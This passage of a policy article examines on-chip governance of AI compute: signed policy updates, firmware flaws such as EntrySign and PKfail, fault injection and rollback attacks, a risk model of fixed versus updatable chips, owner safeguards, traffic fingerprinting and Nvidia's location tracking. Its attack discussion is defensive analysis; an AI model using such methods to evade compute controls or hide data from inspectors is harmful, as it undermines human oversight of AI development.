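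The server maker MiTAC's June 2025 notice, *Security Center*, states that AMD had received no reports of attacks using this flaw. The attack needs administrator access, so it mainly threatens customers who rent part of someone else's machine and rely on the processor to keep their data from the machine's operator. The governor similarly relies on a processor that someone else controls.

Repairing a signature check is harder than repairing most other code, because the check determines which repairs the chip accepts. According to *EntrySign* (2026), a security notice from the makers of the Ubuntu operating system, machines without the new start-up firmware can't verify AMD's new signature format, so they can't load newer microcode. Updated versions of Ubuntu detect these machines and give them the last compatible microcode release, from October 2025.

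A governor would face a similar choice if, say, 5,000 of the 100,000 chips missed the repair. The governor could keep signing policies for them in the old format, which attackers could forge, or leave them on their current policy and withhold their licences. The second option would require a separate licence check that still worked.

AMD lets customers confirm the repair through attestation, so a governor could demand similar proof from each chip. However, AMD warns in its bulletin that malicious microcode could defeat the protections these customers rely on. A chip that had already accepted a forged update might therefore give false proof, unless the attestation came from a part the forged code couldn't reach.

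An attacker can also defeat a correctly written check by physically disturbing the chip so that it skips the check. Petrie and Aarne mention a common defence, which is to repeat important steps and compare the results. If an attacker has a 1% chance of making one check fail, the chance of defeating two independent checks is 0.01% per attempt. If each restart takes ten seconds, adding the second check raises the average time to success from about 17 minutes to 28 hours, which is still a short time for an attacker who has the chip.

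The chip could also lock itself after 100 failed checks. The attacker would then have about a 1% chance of defeating each chip before it locked, so trying all 100,000 chips would yield about 1,000 successes. The other 99,000 would stay locked until the governor unlocked them, which should deter anyone who wants to run a large cluster.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. An attacker would have to compromise two of them to change the decision. However, one compromised processor might be enough to sabotage the chip's normal work.

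### Restoring an old version

The security of rollback protection depends on when the chip raises its stored version number. If the chip raises it before testing version 8, a faulty update could leave the chip with no version it can run. If the chip waits until version 8 has started successfully, the owner may try to interrupt the update before then so that the chip still accepts version 7.

The governor may also want to return to an earlier policy, for example if version 8 halts legitimate work. It shouldn't do this by lowering the stored version number, since an attacker could use the same command. It could instead publish the contents of version 7 as version 9, with new signatures.

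Some systems block flawed versions by name instead of setting a minimum version number. In July 2024, Microsoft blocked flawed start-up modules that computers had accepted as genuine. The industry's shared blocklist lacked those entries for about six months, which left some non-Microsoft devices exposed until Microsoft's list became the new common source. A minimum version number is safer for a chip policy because it excludes every earlier version, including those with undiscovered flaws.

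A chip can also revert to an older version by accident. Ubuntu warns that a machine with an old operating system kernel may fail to load AMD's newer microcode and return to the outdated version in its start-up firmware. A governed chip should therefore report which policy it is running after every restart, not just after every update.

An attacker might restore old data without changing the policy. If the operation log is in ordinary memory, the owner could save a copy at 10^25 operations, continue training to 9×10^25 and then put the old copy back. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the guarantee processor to have a small secure memory that can reveal changes to the larger, less trusted memory. A hash of the latest log would be enough to expose the substitution if the processor updated the hash whenever the log changed.

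### Approved updates with hidden flaws

Signatures show that the named parties approved an update, but not that they understood it. In 2025, researchers found that the laptop maker Clevo had included its private Boot Guard keys in official update packages, which affected several devices. CERT Coordination Center's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025) reports that Clevo withdrew the software but announced no public fix.

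That was presumably an accident, but an insider could also hide a flaw on purpose. For example, version 8 could enforce the cap of 3×10^25 operations correctly except when a job has a particular identifier. Testing on a few chips would almost certainly miss this, and so would a trial on the whole cluster if nobody used the identifier.

Having signers review each update independently lowers the risk that they all miss a flaw. If each of five signers had a 50% chance of finding the flaw, all five would miss it about 3% of the time. If they all relied on one laboratory with the same 50% chance, they would miss it half the time. The signers also need to build the finished file from the source code themselves and compare the hashes. Otherwise, an attacker could tamper with the one computer that builds the file and get five valid signatures on code that nobody had reviewed.

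The hardware that runs the update could also contain a hidden flaw. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. If the processor uses programmable logic, the governor could also load different layouts that do the same job, so a saboteur who altered one part of the circuit wouldn't know in advance what that part would do.

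Approving every program separately may not be enough either. Thiergart and colleagues point out that current AI chips can't prevent attacks that combine individually authorised operations to extract data. Signers would therefore have to consider how an update might interact with everything else the chip accepts.

### Misleading an honest policy

A chip running the correct policy can still reach the wrong conclusion if its readings are false, and the policy can't detect false readings if every source agrees.

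False readings can also influence the next update. An owner who wanted a weaker alarm could disturb the power supply during a new alarm's week-long trial, adding 1,700 false alarms to the roughly 190 that the governor expected. The governor might then decide that the alarm was too sensitive and issue an update that made it less sensitive for everyone, with valid signatures and an honest public explanation.

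An attacker might need very little bad data, as Kimpson's experiment with corrupted reference recordings showed. A governor could reduce this risk by testing alarms on chips from several owners and on some of its own. It should also be suspicious if one owner's chips have ten times as many false alarms as the rest. But if that owner has an unusual type of chip or cooling system, the governor may have no good comparison.

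### Capturing the approval rule

The most damaging forged update might replace the list of signers and leave the training cap unchanged. A governor that discovered a theft of keys after one day could normally install new keys and correct the policy. But if the thief had already replaced the list, the chips would reject the correction as unauthorised.

PCs have a similar master key, called the platform key. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), whoever holds its private half can transfer ownership of the platform or add keys that approve other software. In a case known as PKfail, manufacturers shipped almost 900 device models, by Candid.Technology's count, with test master keys that they should have replaced. Some of these keys had "DO NOT TRUST" in their names, but the firmware never checked for those words. Manufacturers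 have since corrected many of the models through firmware updates, though Intel no longer supported its affected products.

A waiting period might help, in addition to requiring the strictest approval for a new list. The chip would keep the old list for 30 days and then switch only if it received a second approval. Letting the old signers cancel the new list during that time would not be enough, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could hold back the cancellation. A thief who still had the keys could sign the second approval too, but the governor would have a month to discover the theft and replace the keys.

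Designers could also make the list of signers permanent so that nobody could take control of it, but the governor then couldn't replace a signer who lost a key or changed sides. An update can be abusive even if it has all the proper signatures, and neither a stronger signature check nor better key protection would prevent that.

### Comparing fixed and updatable chips

A fixed chip has no update path to capture, but its flaws last as long as the chip. Which design is safer depends on how often flaws appear, how quickly updates repair them and how often the governor loses control of the updates. The following model is only illustrative, and its inputs are assumptions. It uses four quantities:

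- L is the chip's working life in years.
- p_f is the yearly rate at which people discover serious flaws that an update could repair.
- τ is the time in years between the discovery of a flaw and its repair.
- p_k is the yearly rate at which attackers steal the update keys in a way that the governor can't reverse.

Over its life, a chip can expect p_f × L flaws. If each is equally likely to appear at any time, it will have an average of L/2 years left to run on a fixed chip. The expected exposure is therefore

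p_f × L × L/2 = p_f·L²/2.

On an updatable chip, each flaw lasts only τ years, but an irreversible key loss lasts for the rest of the chip's life. The expected exposure is

p_f·L·τ + p_k·L²/2.

The updatable chip has less exposure if

p_k < p_f(1 − 2τ/L).

Suppose L is 5 years, each chip design has about one serious flaw every five years (p_f = 0.2), a repair takes about five weeks (τ = 0.1), and the yearly risk of irreversible key loss is about 2% (p_k = 0.02). The fixed chip's exposure is then 0.2 × 25/2 = 2.5 years. The updatable chip's exposure is 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 years, of which 0.25 comes from key loss. Updating would stop being worthwhile only if p_k rose above 0.192, nearly ten times the assumed rate.

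| Change to the example | Fixed chip | Updatable chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 years | 0.35 years |
| Chip life of 3 years | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Repairs take 83 days | 2.5 | 0.48 |
| Repairs take 18 months | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Key-loss rate of 0.1 a year | 2.5 | 1.35 |
| Key-loss rate of 0.2 a year | 2.5 | 2.6 |

These totals count time twice when two flaws overlap. If flaws and key thefts occur at random, the fixed chip would have at least one weakness for about 1.8 years and the updatable chip for about 0.34 years, so the fixed chip's disadvantage is slightly smaller than it appears.

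### How long repairs really take

Five weeks is optimistic. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4*, Google reported the flaw to AMD on 25 September 2024, and AMD fixed it on 17 December, 83 days later. AMD's bulletin gave April 2025 as the target for repairing one of the affected server families. These dates are for delivery to computer manufacturers, who still had to prepare their own updates for customers. In April 2026, more than 18 months after Google's report, Ubuntu was still making arrangements for unrepaired machines.

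Repair time in the model should also start when an attacker could first use the flaw, which may be long before anyone reports it. Matrosov and Pagani found that one of the private keys in the PKfail case appeared on the software-sharing site GitHub in January 2023, about 18 months before the public disclosure.

With τ at 1.5 years, the updatable chip's modeled exposure is 1.75 years. This is an overestimate, because the formula counts repairs that would finish after the chip's life has ended, and the true figure is about 1.5. Both figures are still less than 2.5, but the updatable chip would now have the advantage only if p_k stayed below 0.08.

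### Owners who refuse repairs

In the model, every chip gets the repair. If updates are voluntary and every owner refuses them, the updatable chip has all the fixed chip's exposure plus the risk of key theft, for a total of 2.75 years. A voluntary update path would therefore be worse than no update path against a determined adversary.

Expiring licences can force owners to install repairs, but not if the flaw disables the licence check. Suppose a quarter of serious flaws do that and owners never repair them. The exposure is then

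0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 2.5 + 0.25 = 0.95 years.

The updatable chip still has a clear advantage, but that advantage depends on a licence check that keeps working despite most flaws in the rest of the firmware. This is a good reason to keep the check small and separate.

### Flaws that no update can repair

Both designs share some hardware flaws. If a sensor doesn't detect a certain kind of drilling, for example, new firmware may not help. If people discover such flaws at a rate of 0.1 a year, the flaws add 0.1 × 25/2 = 1.25 years of exposure to each design, bringing the totals to 3.75 years for the fixed chip and 1.6 for the updatable one. The absolute difference stays the same, but the fixed chip's exposure is now about 2.3 times as high, instead of seven times.

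An updatable chip may also have more repairable flaws, because the update system is extra code and each update can introduce a mistake. Quick repairs limit the effect. With τ at 0.1, the updatable chip would need to have 4.5 serious flaws a year to be as exposed as the fixed chip is with 0.2.

### One theft that affects every chip

The assumed key-loss rate has little evidence behind it. Matrosov and Pagani describe leaks of Boot Guard keys in 2022, 2023 and 2025. If about 30 companies hold such keys, which is only a guess, three leaks in four years would be a rate of about 2.5% per company per year. Unnoticed leaks would make the true rate higher. The keys to a governed AI cluster would probably have better protection than a laptop maker's, but they would also attract much stronger attackers.

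At a rate of 0.02 a year, there is about a 10% chance of an irreversible theft of the update keys during the five years. The thief could use one file to change all 100,000 chips that trust those keys, and might also make them send false reports or stop working. A design flaw in chips with fixed policies could also affect all of them, but an attacker might have to work on each chip by hand to exploit it.

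A year under a thief's control could therefore do much more harm than a year with an ordinary flaw. In the original example, the two designs come out equal if the key theft is 9.6 times as harmful per year:

0.1 + 9.6 × 0.25 = 2.5.

That ratio seems possible for a treaty between rival states, where one side's sudden escape could be worse than years of minor cheating. It seems too high for domestic regulation, where the governor could send inspectors or take the company to court.

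The governor could limit the damage by dividing the chips into ten batches with separate keys. One theft would then free only 10,000 chips, which would need about 290 days instead of 29 for a run of 10^26 operations. But ten sets of keys would need protection. If each set were as likely to be stolen as the single set, the chance of losing at least one in five years would rise from about 10% to 63%. A thief who found all ten in the same building could still take control of the whole cluster.

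## Who controls the policy and what protects owners

The safeguards that keep attackers out of the update path don't stop a governor from misusing it. If version 9 of the policy has enough valid signatures, all 100,000 chips in the example will accept it, even if its real purpose is to copy the owner's models or help a competitor. Nobody has yet governed AI chips this way, so these dangers are hypothetical, but they affect who would agree to buy such chips.

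### What a governor could do with a valid update

Dalrymple divides control between the owner and the governor using three standard aims of computer security. Confidentiality means that nobody else can read the owner's data, integrity means that nobody else can alter it, and availability means that the owner can run computations. He wants owners to count on confidentiality and integrity whatever firmware arrives later, and the governor would control only availability.

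Surveillance would break this division. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 GB. If an update made every chip hide 1 kilobyte a second in its outgoing reports, the cluster would give away the whole model in

2×10^12 bytes ÷ (100,000 × 1,000 bytes per second) = 20,000 seconds,

or about five and a half hours. Even a declared compute graph, with no weights in it, could show a competitor how the owner designs its models.

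A governor could also favour one company with a rule that applies to everyone. Suppose a domestic company has already trained a model with 9×10^25 operations when the governor cuts the cap to 3×10^25. No rival can then legally use as much compute to train a model. The governor may have had good safety reasons for the cut, but nobody could tell from the chip whether it did. A rule can single out an owner without naming it. If only one company has a cluster of more than 90,000 chips, a new limit of 90,000 chips per cluster affects only that company.

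The governor might be able to coerce owners without an update. In a trade dispute, it could refuse to renew seven-day licences, and the cluster would be idle within a week. Aarne and Petrie describe a less visible version, in which one bloc of states builds the guarantee processors for another bloc's chips. Deliberate flaws in the licence mechanism could let the first bloc restrict those chips in ways the second didn't expect.

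### The case for updatable control

The main argument for accepting these risks is that nobody knows which rules AI will need over a chip's lifetime. Dalrymple's examples go well beyond a training cap. A governor could require safety tests for large runs and keep the new model's weights encrypted on the chips until the model passed. The governor could also limit how many advanced AI agents run worldwide, with perhaps 50,000 tradable permits that work like taxi medallions.

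He thinks the same hardware could give owners rights they don't have today. Parties to an agreement could share a powerful model that each could run on its own chips but not retrain. The developer couldn't withdraw access later, whereas it can when a customer uses a model through a cloud service.

Governments without precise controls may also use blunt ones. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes an American reseller who says that honest, fully vetted customers in Malaysia now face a new layer of compliance. If chips could prove how their owners used them, governments might allow some sales they now delay or block.

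Even Nvidia accepts that the rules have to change over time. It said on 30 November 2026 that it had confidence in Congress to set limits on chip exports and adapt them as technology advances. The disagreement is about whether a new rule should apply to chips that customers already own.

### The case against it

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, argues that any built-in way to disable a chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares such controls to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia's main example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and Nvidia says the government's access undermined confidence in the system.

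The Clipper Chip is a closer precedent for surveillance than for a compute cap, because it threatened confidentiality, whereas a cap restricts availability. But if updates can change anything the chip does, an owner's only protection against a cap becoming surveillance is the governor's promise. Nvidia's warning about single points of failure also applies to the update keys.

Nvidia's preferred alternative is optional software that the user controls. This still requires some trust in Nvidia, since the H100's secure boot accepts only firmware with a valid signature, but an owner who distrusts an update can decline it. Compulsory updates would remove that choice even if the governor published every policy.

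China's cyberspace regulator raised similar fears from the buyer's side on 31 July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claimed that American AI experts had revealed mature tracking and remote shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips. Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia denied its chips have backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. American lawmakers had introduced their tracking bill less than three months earlier and hadn't passed it, so even the prospect of a control can damage trust.

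Buyers who lose trust may turn to other suppliers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), former congressman Todd Tiahrt recalls voting for a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. Tiahrt fears the same result for AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

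Huawei's growth is weak evidence about on-chip controls, because it happened without a mandate for them. Tiahrt himself attributes much of it to export restrictions. The reseller Martin quoted said his company would readily install Nvidia's tracking tool if that helped customers get approval. Buyers may tolerate tracking when they have no equally good alternative, but a mechanism that could shut down their data centres would be much harder to accept. The risk of losing customers would largely disappear if every major supplier adopted the same controls. That would probably require an agreement between the US and China, and China already suspects American chips of containing backdoors.

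### Open and duplicated designs

Aarne and Petrie doubt that rival states could simply adopt existing commercial security features. Manufacturers rush their chips to market, and buyers can't easily judge how secure the chips are. A better starting point would be open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which are both roots of trust, and seL4, the core of a highly secure operating system.

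An open design can still contain a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest that rival states design the hardware together and justify each choice in detail, so that a choice made for an ulterior motive stands out. This matters most for the secure enclosure, because physical protection is a less established science than cryptography and is harder to verify mathematically.

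If states couldn't work together that closely, two blocs could each supply a guarantee processor built to the same specification. The device would lock whenever the two outputs differed, so a backdoor in one processor would be of little use. Each bloc could also supply an enclosure, with one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie think the idea would still be workable if overhead rose from, for example, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

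Duplication protects the owner's secrets better than it protects availability. Either bloc could stop a chip by making its own processor disagree with the other. A company in a third country would depend on the goodwill of both blocs. None of these designs would prevent abuse through a policy that the signers had openly approved.

### Published policies and hidden levers

Attestation would let owners partly check whether a policy meets Dalrymple's criterion that nobody can secretly cut off their work. But he would allow a policy to contain confidential data, which could hide a way to do this. For example, a list of forbidden jobs might contain only hashes, and a single 32-byte hash would be enough to identify one company's chip. Reviewers whom the owners trust would have to inspect this data.

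Licences are a harder problem because the governor can cut off an owner by doing nothing. To meet the criterion, the published policy would have to state the possible grounds for refusing a licence, and the governor would have to publish each refusal. Even then, the criterion would rule out only secret shutdowns, and a governor could still openly cut off a company.

Requiring several signatures protects owners against abusive updates but makes it easier to withhold their licences. Chips could instead run until enough signers ordered them to stop, but an owner could block the order. Designers therefore must decide whether a chip that receives no message should continue or stop.

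A compromise, similar to the fallback rules in the 2024 interim report, would let chips without a current licence work only in small groups. A group of 1,000 chips would need about eight years to reach 10^26 operations, so the company could keep serving customers but couldn't complete a large training run soon enough to be useful.

### Limits on updates, notice and appeal

The best protection against surveillance would be a limit on outgoing data that no update could change. If fixed circuits let each chip send out only 1 kilobyte a day, leaking the 2,000 GB model would take the whole cluster 55 years instead of five and a half hours. A 32-byte encryption key would still fit in a single report, so reports should also have a fixed format, and the owner should be able to inspect each one before it leaves. In the most sensitive data centres, a data diode could block outgoing reports entirely.

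Limits like these are much less ambitious than Dalrymple's original plan for rules that restrict all future rules, because the designers only have to control one outgoing channel.

A notice period would give owners time to object to a new policy or prepare for it, but a 30-day wait would rule out updates every ten minutes in an emergency. As a compromise, the chip could accept emergency halts of at most 72 hours, and no more than one in any 30 days. The governor could then respond quickly to a crisis but could take away at most 10% of the owner's working time without following the ordinary procedure. If the crisis lasted longer than three days, the signers would have to approve an ordinary policy before the halt ended.

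An appeal needs a court or an independent panel to hear it, and a rule about what the chips may do until the decision. If the example company kept its cluster running during a 30-day appeal, it could complete a full run under the old cap, but if it had to stop, it would lose a month's work even if it won. Letting the chips work only in small groups until the decision would reduce both problems.

Within one country, a court might order the governor to sign a licence or pay compensation. Owners would have much less protection under a treaty between rival states, because an international panel might have no way to make the signers obey.

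### Checking traffic without a trusted chip

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to check a data centre without putting any policy on its chips. A "Secure Gateway Device" would record a hash of everything that enters or leaves the cluster. An inspector could later ask to have the original data checked against the hashes.

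The designers focused on data centres that answer customers' requests to language models. The procedure would run as follows:

1. Physical monitoring ensures that all traffic between the AI chips and the outside world passes through the device.
2. The device removes places where the operator could hide messages. It changes the timing of each packet of data and rewrites parts of its header, such as port numbers.
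3. The new header values have to be random, because predictable ones would let outsiders hijack the connection. The operator and the inspector generate them together by a "coin-flip" protocol, so that neither can choose the result.
4. The device computes a hash of the packet's contents and sends it to the inspector along an optical fibre.
5. A passive splitter in the fibre gives the operator a copy of the signal. The operator can therefore confirm that the inspector receives only the hashes, but can't alter them.
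6. The operator stores the original data for as long as the agreement requires.
7. The inspector later picks some of the hashes. The operator sends the matching data to a separate secure facility, which repeats the computations and checks the results without showing the data to the inspector.

The two sides don't need a processor they both trust. Each relies on some components of its own and can observe what the other components produce. The splitter is a simple optical part with no software.

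The inspector doesn't have to check everything. If 0.1% of the records are false, the chance that 3,200 random checks will find at least one is

1 − 0.999^3,200 = 96%,

however much traffic there is. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts.

Storage could be a larger burden. They assume a chatbot service adds about 200 bytes of packaging to every token it sends. If the example cluster produced 10 million tokens a second, the packaging alone would come to about 170,000 GB a day before compression.

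For the owner, the main advantage is that the device gives the governor no control over the chips. The device couldn't install a policy or stop a chip, and the inspector would receive only hashes. The same features limit what the device can enforce. It wouldn't prevent the example company from training a forbidden model inside the cluster, but it would make it hard to take the model out unnoticed. If the company used the model to answer customers, recomputing those answers with the declared model should reveal the difference.

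AI computations don't always give exactly the same result when repeated, and an operator might hide information in the variation. The device also does not detect a second, undeclared data centre, and someone else has to decide whether the declared work is legal. Cankaya and colleagues suggest extra taps on the connections between chips, which could capture data from the computation itself.

If the operator refused to hand over the data, the inspector would have to rely on courts, sanctions or the other parties to a treaty. The method therefore works much better against a covert adversary than against one who has openly left the agreement.

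### Tracking Nvidia's chips

The controls in use at the end of 2026 are much simpler than any of these designs. They are mostly meant to stop smuggling by establishing where chips are.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the US to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers use the tool to confirm the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about as many as the cluster in the example. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

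The requirement is a change from Nvidia's earlier position. Before the location feature was released, TRT World described it as an optional update that customers could install themselves. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on the customer's servers collects readings from the chips and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program can read data but not change anything. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, it can also use attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine.

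Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start or exactly how auditors will check locations. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for providers who don't comply.

The location feature estimates distance from communication delays. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed answer, and the server measures the delay. If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, even a signal moving at the speed of light can have travelled at most 3,000 km, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. For a server in Kuala Lumpur, that distance would rule out mainland China. An owner could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away but couldn't make it seem closer.

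Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate that a worldwide location verification system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. It also notes that the method needs no kill switch.

A location check can't show whether a chip is training a model, because the result is the same whatever the chip is computing. It also can't disable a chip found in the wrong country, or show who is using a chip remotely. Fleet Intelligence also collects other readings, which Nvidia presents as a way to monitor the chips' health. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised training from ordinary readings of this kind, so an owner might reasonably ask for a promise that nobody will later use the data to detect training.

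### The Chip Security Act and the licensing plan

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of anti-smuggling check for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Standard reports that manufacturers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

The Chip Security Act leaves the choice of method fairly open. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows software, firmware and hardware mechanisms as well as physical ones such as periodic inspections. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill. Rehman claims no legal expertise but makes the sound point that inspections should be random, because an owner who knew the date could move chips beforehand.

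The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, has opposed the bill from early on. In July 2025, it and other industry groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of whether they were technically feasible. In March 2026, the association described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

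Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could comply, according to Infobae. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. Still, the industry's claim that tracking may be infeasible is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence, although the bill might require stronger proof of location than that tool provides.

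By early December 2026, the act was close to passing. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose consent it needed, according to people who spoke anonymously about the negotiations. They said the text had changed very little and that the final bill could appear within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but both houses still had to pass this year's.

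The act would help the government locate diverted chips but wouldn't give it a way to turn them off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor. Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. That would bring American law much closer to the designs of CNAS and Petrie. It would also raise questions about refusal and appeal that a tracking law can mostly avoid. The chips would still need suitable detectors to measure training.
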